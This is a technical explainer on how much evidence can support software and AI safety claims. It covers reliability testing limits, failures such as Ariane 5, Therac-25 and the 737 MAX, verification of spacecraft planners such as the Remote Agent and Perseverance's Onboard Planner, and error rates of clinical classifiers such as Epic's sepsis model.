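After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running a further billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. An assessor can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and needs separate evidence for that belief.

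Finding and fixing faults helps less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining ones take longer to find and matter less when removed. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, after the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so operating hours on the old version count for the new one only if someone can show that the change did no harm.

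Testing can be sped up by running many copies at once, since ten thousand copies would cut 340,000 years to 34, and by using emulators that run faster than real time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast, cheap computers have made much longer tests feasible. The test equipment is still open to doubt, because more hours of the same test don't help if the emulator leaves out a situation or the program that marks the results misses some wrong outputs. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, for all software. The strongest claim that can be supported depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

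In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers couldn't use failure data from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the demands an environment makes on software. If a program has run for twenty years in one plant without failing, an assessor therefore has no standard correction for converting that record into a failure rate for a second plant. The assessor has to find out whether the second plant produces inputs that the first one did not.

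### Probability of perfection

*The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) explains why someone might believe that a program never fails, yet doubt that it fails only once in a billion hours. Anyone making the second claim accepts that the program has faults, and showing that they almost never matter takes an impracticable amount of testing. The claim that there are no faults can instead be supported by logic, because the program may be so simple that engineers can check that its specification describes what they need, then prove that the code meets the specification. They can't be certain that they have succeeded, so an assessor gives a probability of perfection, which is the probability that the program will never fail because of its design, however long it runs.

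In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) show why this kind of claim is useful over a long operating life. The chance that a faulty program completes a run of independent uses without failure falls towards zero as the run grows. A perfect program never fails, so the probability of no failures is always at least the probability of perfection. The paper's example is a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, or 3 billion trips in total. If the system failed on one trip in a billion, it would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without failure. A 90% probability that the system is perfect would guarantee at least a 90% chance of no failures.

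Claiming that a system is perfect is less useful when the system rarely has to act. Bertolino and Strigini also consider a nuclear protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years. If its probability of failure is 1 in 1,000 per demand, it has a 94% chance of handling all 60 demands. Statistical tests can support a failure probability of that size, so an assessor may not need to argue for perfection.

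Perfection can also help when a simple backup protects a complex main system. Littlewood pessimistically assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The pair then fails only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. If those two events are independent, their probabilities multiply. At Sizewell B, the main protection system could support a claim of 10⁻³ failures per demand and the two systems together needed 10⁻⁷, so the probability that the backup was imperfect would have to be no more than 10⁻⁴. Independence is easier to accept here than between the failures of two programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

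Few programs are simple enough for a high probability of perfection to be plausible. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability above 90% is plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, after thorough checking. It may also be plausible for a larger program if the claim covers only one kind of failure and a proof rules that kind out. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini were more doubtful, saying that proof could not yet give almost complete assurance for any practical problem. By 2011 they thought the methods had improved, but people still weren't recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. The probability therefore remains an expert's judgement, and statistics from similar earlier systems are rarely good enough to settle it.

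A learned model with a known error rate can't support this kind of claim. Only a faulty program can fail, so one confirmed error reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Retraining the model on its known errors would change its parameters, and the new model would need new tests and would probably make errors of its own. An engineer might still be able to argue for a narrower claim, such as that a few lines of ordinary code will always keep the model's output between 0 and 100, but this wouldn't show that the output was correct.

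### Three controllers whose evidence did not transfer

The reused Ariane 4 software that shut down on Ariane 5's maiden flight was in the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and motion. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the rocket's loss to a function that aligned the system before lift-off. On Ariane 4 the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that a late pause in the countdown wouldn't force engineers to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5's engineers kept this unneeded feature so that the two systems would have common software.

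The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, and left the other three because they reasoned that those had physical limits or a large margin. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The number became too large to convert, and the main and backup units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

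A single test run with Ariane 4 values would have covered the line that failed on Ariane 5. With respect to this fault, the software was perfect on Ariane 4, because the variable could never reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory. Bertolino and Strigini note that on Ariane 5 the defect was certain to destroy the mission. A claim that software is perfect must therefore specify the conditions of use, just as a failure rate must.

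According to Lions, a ground test that fed the unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's flight would have revealed the fault, so finding it did not require 340,000 years of testing. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit's tests did not cover it. In 1992 they also decided to simulate the unit in tests of the whole control system, partly because they considered the real one already fully qualified. The board called it a definite risk to assume that separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated such equipment.

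The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The accidents were never officially investigated, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives a detailed history based on lawsuits, government documents and correspondence. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which prevented unsafe operation whatever the software did. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and gave the software more responsibility for safety. It also reused some of the earlier software.

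AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator corrected a treatment setting within about 8 seconds, while the machine was still positioning its magnets. The screen showed the new setting, but part of the program had not registered the change. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 had the same software error and that its interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-20's record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together. A count of how often the interlocks had stopped the machine would have been better evidence about the software alone.

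Fixing the fault behind the Tyler accidents would not have prevented the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A different software error there gave a patient perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of the prescribed 86. AECL then recalled the machine for extensive changes, including hardware protection against software errors.

On the 737 MAX, an assumption about the pilots failed. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes two crashes in which the aircraft's automated flight control was an area of interest. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about 6 minutes after taking off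 from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing everyone on both aircraft.

Boeing's hazard assessments for the flight controls, including MCAS, relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to a failure. In announcing its recommendations, the US National Transportation Safety Board said the crews' responses to unintended MCAS operation on the two accident flights did not match those assumptions. Boeing had counted on pilots to stop MCAS, so MCAS had more authority on those flights than Boeing had assumed in its assessments. FAA (2022), a review of the aircraft, lists as safety issues MCAS's authority over the tail setting, its use of a single sensor for the angle of the wing to the airflow, and resets that let it repeat its command.

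Flight Safety Foundation reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots had faced several alarms and alerts at once. The regulator's guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for simultaneous alerts. Neither a stability proof nor full MC/DC would have tested these assumptions, because they concerned the pilots rather than the software. Simulator trials could have tested them if ordinary crews had taken part and the simulator had produced every alert that a faulty sensor would set off.

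## Constraint-based planners: checking the plan, the model and the search

A constraint-based planner produces a plan but doesn't carry it out. Another program, the executive, does that by starting and stopping each activity.

### A small schedule

Suppose a rover's battery holds 100 watt-hours (Wh) and must never fall below 40. In the engineers' model, driving uses 30 Wh, work with the robotic arm 25 and a radio pass 10. The planner has one variable for each activity, which is 1 if the activity is in the plan and 0 if it isn't. If the variables are d, a and r, the constraint is

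30d + 25a + 10r ≤ 60.

The three variables allow eight combinations, and seven of them satisfy the constraint. The planner may choose any two activities but not all three, which would use 65 Wh.

Search is how the planner finds a combination that works. Trying all eight is easy, but each extra activity doubles the number, and 100 activities allow more than 10³⁰ combinations even before the planner chooses start times. Many planners therefore take shortcuts. A greedy planner goes through the activities in order of priority and keeps each one that fits. If the order is driving, arm work, radio, it keeps the first two and has no room for the radio pass. If the radio pass is compulsory, the search fails, even though driving and the radio pass would fit together. A planner that backtracks would drop the arm work and try again, which takes more time.

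Now suppose the sand is soft and driving really uses 45 Wh.

| Plan | Charge left in the model | Charge really left |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and arm work | 45 Wh | 30 Wh |
| Driving and radio pass | 60 Wh | 45 Wh |
| Arm work and radio pass | 65 Wh | 65 Wh |
| All three | 35 Wh | 20 Wh |

The plan of driving and arm work passes every check against the model, yet it leaves the battery 10 Wh below its limit. "The planner is safe" therefore combines four claims, which need different evidence:

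- The plan satisfies the model. A separate program can check this for every plan.
- The model matches the world. This needs measurements of real drives, temperatures and batteries, and review by people who know the machine.
- The search finds a plan in time. This needs an argument that the search always stops, and timed tests on the real computer with the kinds of goals it will receive.
- The executive carries the plan out correctly. This needs tests on real hardware and, because activities overlap, a method that covers the different orders in which events can happen.

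In the soft sand, only the claim about the model is false. The plan had 5 Wh to spare, so it is safe wherever driving uses no more than 35 Wh. Anyone who wants to use the plan on new ground needs to measure how much energy driving uses there, which more tests of the planner won't show.

### Plan checkers and proofs that no plan exists

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) mentions two programs that check plans, VAL and INVAL. A checker steps through the plan and confirms that each action is allowed in the state where it is taken and that the last one reaches the goal. The result doesn't depend on how the plan was produced. If a team replaced its planner with a language model, a plan that passed the checker would satisfy the planning model just as surely as before. Researchers have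 proved some checkers correct against a mathematical definition of the planning language.

When a planner reports that no plan exists, there are no steps to check. Such a report can matter for safety because, if engineers set a dangerous state as the goal, "no plan exists" means that no sequence of modelled actions leads to that state.

Dold and colleagues describe a certificate that a separate program can check in such cases. It contains an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever actions the system takes. Suppose the rover's planner reports that no plan can include all three activities and leave 40 Wh. A suitable invariant is that the remaining charge plus the energy used by completed activities is at most 100 Wh. This is true at the start, when the charge is 100 Wh and no activity is complete. It stays true because each activity subtracts from the charge exactly what it adds to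 the energy used. Once all three activities are complete, they have used 65 Wh, so at most 35 Wh can remain, which is less than 40 Wh. The checker can confirm these steps without repeating the search. The same method can prove that a plan is optimal.

For realistic problems, the certificate can be extremely long. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) describes a system for certifying that a problem has no plan when actions take time and overlap. The system translates the problem into a network of simple machines with clocks. An ordinary program explores the network and writes a certificate, which is then examined by a checker that has itself been proved correct. Out of 397 benchmark problems, the system certified 75 as having no plan. It ran out of time or memory on 311, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes, and gave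 no verdict on the other 11. The rival tools, which offered no such proof, each reported between 2 and 146 problems as having no plan.

A bug in the ordinary program can make it crash, but can't make the system falsely report that no plan exists, because the checker would reject the certificate. Users still have to trust some parts, including the compiler, the hardware and the grounder, which turns general actions such as "drive to x" into specific ones. If the grounder left out an action that recharged the battery, the system could correctly prove that the problem without that action had no plan, even though the original problem had one.

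Language models wrote more than 99% of the part of the correctness proof that deals with numerical quantities. The proof software Isabelle checks every step, so their use is less of a concern than it would be for unchecked code. People still have to confirm that the theorem states the property they intended.

Certificates are unavailable for many planners, and a tester may not know the best plan for a problem. Metamorphic testing requires neither, because it compares a planner's answers to related problems. If the rover starts with 110 Wh instead of 100, for example, its best plan should be at least as good, so a worse plan reveals a fault. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies this approach to embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. A planner can pass such comparisons and still give poor answers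 to both problems.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 a NASA program called the Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It combined a planner, an executive and a program that diagnosed faults. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had analysed part of the executive with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach, including every order in which simultaneous tasks can take their steps. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues translated about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model by hand, which took about 12 person-weeks.

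The analysis found five errors. The paper's abstract calls them concurrency errors, meaning errors in how simultaneous tasks interact, but the body describes one as a harmless inefficiency. Another error was in a task that watched for changes on the spacecraft. The task checked whether anything had changed and, if not, slept until the next change. It missed any change that came after the check but before it went to sleep. The researchers suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

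On 18 May 1999, less than a day into the flight experiment, the executive stopped issuing commands because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This deadlock came from the same mistake, an interruptible gap between a check and a wait, in a different part of the executive that programmers had written after the 1997 analysis ended. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had never triggered the deadlock, because it required very precise timing.

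The 1997 result was sound evidence about the code it covered, but a manager who heard only that "model checking has been applied to the executive" could easily have thought the rest had been checked too. Havelund and colleagues had set out to evaluate the technique and didn't have the resources to check everything. After the flight, a team that did not know where the fault lay found it over a weekend. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because the code resembled the 1997 error, and used a model checker to demonstrate the deadlock. Knowing how the first code had failed helped the team find the fault in the second, even though the verification itself didn't transfer.

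Neither analysis covered the planner. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes tests of whether it produced a plan within the time limit and whether the plan was correct. Checking plans only against the planner's own model would have missed mistakes in the model. Spacecraft engineers therefore reviewed a separate list of requirements in English, and a program checked each plan against a version of the list written in formal logic. This gave some evidence about the model as well as the plans, though the list could also be incomplete.

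The planner had billions of possible inputs, and running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks. The testers chose many of the cases so that every pair of input values appeared together at least once. Together with a set that changed one value at a time, these cases found 88% of the known bugs that led to wrong plans or no plan, but only half of those in the planner's interfaces and search engine. The pairwise cases missed one bug that depended on three values at once. There was no accepted measure of how thoroughly tests cover a planner's model, so the team couldn't say how much remained untested.

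The planner had no faults in flight, but shortly before the flight, the evidence that it could find plans in time had weakened without any change to its code. Most of the tests used a six-day scenario. In March 1999 the mission asked for changes to the goals, and the team compressed the scenario into two days. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) reports that this removed the spare time between activities, and the planner had to backtrack more. The testers had also assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when some turns could take over an hour. In most of the problems found in 1999, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in time. The team ran 88 new cases, found two more bugs, and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times. They prepared a fallback procedure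 for that case.

### How JPL tested Perseverance's Onboard Planner

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. At first its operators sent it a timetable with fixed start times and generous margins, which wasted time and energy whenever an activity finished early. Since 5 October 2023, the Onboard Planner has revised the schedule on the rover itself. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested the planner's first release.

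The planner is greedy and never backtracks, so it can miss a better schedule. JPL accepted this because the rover's computer runs at only 133 MHz and has other critical work to do. A separate plan controller acts as the executive. It starts activities early or late, checks that the rover has the resources for each one, and triggers rescheduling when events depart too far from the schedule.

Reich and Chien (2025) argue in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that the search always stops because the input limits the amount of work in every part of the algorithm. One calculation might have run indefinitely, so engineers replaced it with a lookup table. The argument would hold for the same algorithm on any rover, but JPL's estimate that a run takes less than 30 seconds, and at most 60, applies only to this rover's computer and to plans of this size.

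The test campaign began in October 2021. JPL already had experience with planners on two Earth satellites, EO-1 and IPEX, and the one on EO-1 had operated for more than 12 years. The tests for those planners mostly ran whole mission scenarios with variations. Reich and Chien judged that this method wasn't enough for Perseverance, because the rover is more complex, Mars is more variable than orbit, and a rover's activities are harder to predict. JPL mainly tested capabilities one at a time instead:

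- keeping within limits on time, power, energy and shared equipment
- respecting dependencies between activities
- heating motors and instruments before and during use
- waking the rover and putting it to sleep
- handing over from one plan to the next
- finishing each schedule quickly enough
- working with the rover's fault protection

In one dependency test, activity C could run only if A succeeded and B finished. The test engineer forced A to fail, and C correctly dropped out of the schedule. Two later activities, D and E, still ran because D needed C either to finish or to be absent, and E needed the same of D. If absence were not allowed, one failed activity could cancel the rest of the day's activities.

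The team also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out, using about 500 Martian days of data on durations, temperatures and battery charge. This evidence from the planner's actual environment was good enough for JPL to drop its formal programme of randomised simulations. Reich and Chien say those simulations would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

Most tests used a software simulator that ran several times faster than real time. Others used the same type of flight computer as the rover's, or the rover's near-identical twin on Earth. For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 154 satisfied requirements in 32 groups of tests, and 57 anomalies that the team resolved, some by changing the software and others with workarounds such as a new rule for operators. Such a rule leaves the fault in place, so anyone who reuses the software would need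 to adopt the rule too. Reich and Chien later counted 182 test cases in 35 groups, with 59 problem reports from testing and 6 from flight.

Several of the critical anomalies involved heating. The planner has to predict how long a motor will take to warm up, which depends on the time of day and on whether a neighbouring activity has already heated it. Control of the heaters also passes to another unit when the main computer sleeps. A heating fault can therefore come from the temperature model, the schedule or the handover, and a plan checker would catch only a schedule that broke the model's rules.

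### From simulation to Mars

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes three trials that JPL ran on the Perseverance rover between May and July 2023, partly to confirm that earlier testing in simulators was "applicable to flight". In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added communication, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner ran real engineering and science activities for a whole Martian day. In August, JPL held a two-week rehearsal on the rover's twin on Earth, with the usual staff and deadlines. The rehearsal met all its objectives except heating across a handover between plans, which it met partly.

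In the first release, the planner could stretch, shrink or shift activities but had to keep their order. The second release let it reorder them and add optional ones when there was energy to spare. JPL never switched on some other features because their benefits didn't justify the cost of testing and preparing them. The operating record therefore contains no evidence about those features.

Between October 2023 and early 2025, operators filed 159 anomaly reports across the whole mission. Of these, 25 were connected with the new way of working, covering ground tools and procedures as well as the planner. Waldram classes six of the 25 as related to activity failures. He attributes 1.5 of the six to the planner's flight software (one had several causes), 3.5 to heating, including scripts people prepared on the ground, and 1 to a ground process. At least on this small count, the planner's own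 code caused fewer failures than the information people gave it.

Perseverance's power model predicts that the battery will fall lower than it does, which is the opposite of the error in the soft-sand example. This leaves less time for science but is safer than overestimating the charge. Plans for long drives must keep the battery at or above 40%, and the rover can cut a drive short if the charge drops too far. In the soft-sand example, a cutoff at 40 Wh would protect the rover if the drive came last. If the drive came first, it would end with 55 Wh left and wouldn't trigger the cutoff, so the rover would need another check before starting the arm work.

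*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 Martian days and run its scheduling procedure 10,688 times. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, 96% of optional activities succeeded. No anomaly had forced the mission back to fixed timetables by September, although it returned to them for planned breaks such as solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact. By December 2025, the totals were over 400 plans and 700 days (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

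None of the 384 plans had an anomaly serious enough to force a return, which implies a rate of at most about 0.8% per plan. Using the 10,688 scheduling runs instead would give 0.03%, but runs within a plan share the same goals, weather and battery, so they are not independent trials. The 0.8% is also rough because the record mixes two releases of the software. It applies to the planner together with the people who prepare each plan and the fault protection that can step in, so it doesn't measure how the planner would perform without them. It also doesn't cover the driving routes that a language model has since drafted for Perseverance, because the planner decides when a drive happens, not which way the rover goes.

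## Classifiers: error rates on a stated population

A program can check a rover's plan against written rules, but nobody can write rules that separate every patient who will develop sepsis from every patient who won't. A classifier instead learns its rule from past cases, and some of its answers will be wrong. Two patients can have the same pulse, temperature and blood test results, but only one may develop sepsis. A rule that uses only those measurements has to give both patients the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them. If 30 in every 100 patients with a particular record develop sepsis, even the best rule will misclassify 30 of them. More training on the same measurements won't lower that number, though extra measurements might.

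A claim about a classifier is therefore statistical and has to specify a population, as in "among adults admitted to this hospital, the alert misses no more than 20% of sepsis cases." The zero-failure bound is rarely useful here because any reasonably large test will contain errors, so the assessor estimates the error rate instead. The precision of an estimated miss rate depends on how many patients in the test had the condition. The sepsis alert in the earlier example caught 16 of 20 cases, or 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

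### Measures of error

Most classifiers calculate a score for each record and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The usual measures are:

- Sensitivity: the proportion of patients with the condition who trigger an alert.
- Specificity: the proportion of patients without the condition who don't trigger one.
- Positive predictive value: the proportion of alerts that are right.
- Calibration: how well the stated probabilities match what happens. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk have the condition.

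Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

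AUROC measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate the two groups, and doesn't depend on calibration. If a developer halved every probability, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 20% risk.

### The same classifier in two populations

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients. At one hospital 5% of those patients have the condition, and at the other 0.5% do.

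| | 5% have the condition | 0.5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 45 |
| Patients without the condition | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| False alarms | 475 | about 498 |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 8% |

If p is the proportion of patients with the condition, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

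Both hospitals use the same classifier, but about half of its alerts are correct at the first and about one in twelve at the second. If a supplier advertises that "half of all alerts are correct," that figure depends on the first hospital's patients as much as on the software.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a learned model and the data it receives in use. The table lists three kinds, which need different tests.

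| What changes | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (data drift) | The new hospital has older patients or orders a certain blood test less often | Compare records from the two hospitals; nobody needs to know who had sepsis |
| How common each category is | Sepsis affects 0.5% of patients instead of 5% | Establish the diagnosis for a random sample of the new patients and count the cases |
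| The relation between inputs and category (concept drift) | A new drug hides fever, so a normal temperature is less reassuring | Compare how often patients with similar records have sepsis at each hospital |

An assessor can compare the inputs by training a second classifier to guess which hospital a record came from. If it does much better than chance on records it hasn't seen, the inputs differ. That difference doesn't prove that the original classifier will make more errors. Its error rate may also rise when no difference is found, because the relation between inputs and diagnosis may have changed. The assessor needs diagnoses to test that relation, including those of patients who triggered no alert.

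The three kinds of change often occur together. If sepsis becomes rarer overall, it also becomes rarer among patients with any given record, so the assessor has to account for the change in frequency before concluding that the relation between records and sepsis has changed. When that relation is stable, reweighting the old results can correct for some other changes.

A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on how the condition is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model on 198,494 hospital visits and stays and compared its scores with three established definitions of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A hospital therefore can't adopt an accuracy figure from another hospital that defines sepsis differently.

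### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's outputs into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose the classifier predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. Its developers take 99 patients with known outcomes whose data wasn't used in training, and calculate the misfit between each patient's predicted risk and outcome. If a patient who died had a predicted risk of 30%, the misfit is 0.7. The developers use the 90th smallest of the 99 misfits as a cutoff.

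For a new patient, the set includes every answer whose misfit is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, a patient with a 20% predicted risk of death gets only "survives", because "dies" has a misfit of 0.8. A patient with a 50% risk gets both answers, so the set is certain to include the right one but doesn't help anyone decide.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that swapping any of them would leave the probabilities unchanged, the new patient's misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, though a poor one will often produce sets too large to be useful.

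Patients at a new hospital are usually not exchangeable with those used for calibration. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that, for image models, the guarantee fails if the inputs or the category frequencies shift, and recommends recalibrating on data from the new setting. The guarantee is also only an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, prediction sets that contained the right answer for 95% of the other patients but for nobody with sepsis would still meet the 90% target, because they would contain it for 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%, of all patients.

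You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, measured the loss with intensive-care records from 82 hospitals, using different hospitals for calibration and testing. They split patients by whether the record contained a particular measurement. In whichever group did worse, coverage differed from the 90% target by an average of 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the classifier. This error is modest, but the researchers pooled patients from many hospitals, and they show that errors in opposite directions can cancel out when pooled. For example, coverage of 85% at one hospital and 95% at another would average 90%, even though the first hospital was below the target.

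Coverage can also collapse when a classifier is used on a new population. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers for kidney disease on patients from a hospital in India and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from between 80% and 98% to between 21% and 25%, which illustrates that the method can keep producing "90%" sets when their actual coverage is far lower. The test was deliberately harsh, since the Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data, so the result isn't a guide to the usual loss.

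### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, developed a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

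In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a retrospective test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

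An AUROC doesn't determine the sensitivity at a given threshold, but it gives a rough estimate if the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption and at the same specificity, Epic's range corresponds to a sensitivity of about 52% to 65%. An AUROC of 0.63 corresponds to about 31%, close to what the Michigan team measured.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined the task differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two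 sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and said a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the model and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals in one study ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis frequency alone can't lower an AUROC, so patients with and without sepsis were probably harder to tell apart at those hospitals.

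### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

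| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so discrimination transferred well, but the threshold did not. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The base-rate example is also too simple for real hospitals because it kept specificity fixed. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were correct because its specificity was much lower.

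The study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, when the model can't give a reliable score. If they count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the study effectively tested four related models. A fifth hospital can take the study as evidence that local adjustment often works, but it still has to test its own adjusted model.

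Intensive-care prediction models, including those for sepsis, often perform worse at new hospitals. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 included a test at a hospital that had supplied none of the development data. In those tests, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of them. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140, so the average loss is a poor guide to the result at any one hospital. Two American datasets appeared in 83% of the external tests, which leaves less evidence about hospitals elsewhere.

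### How staff change the harm and the data

The harm from a classifier's errors depends on what staff do with its alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that hospitals would have to handle or silence about 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Nurses who see that many false alarms may start to ignore alerts. If they ignore half at random, a classifier with 90% sensitivity will prompt action in only 45% of sepsis cases.

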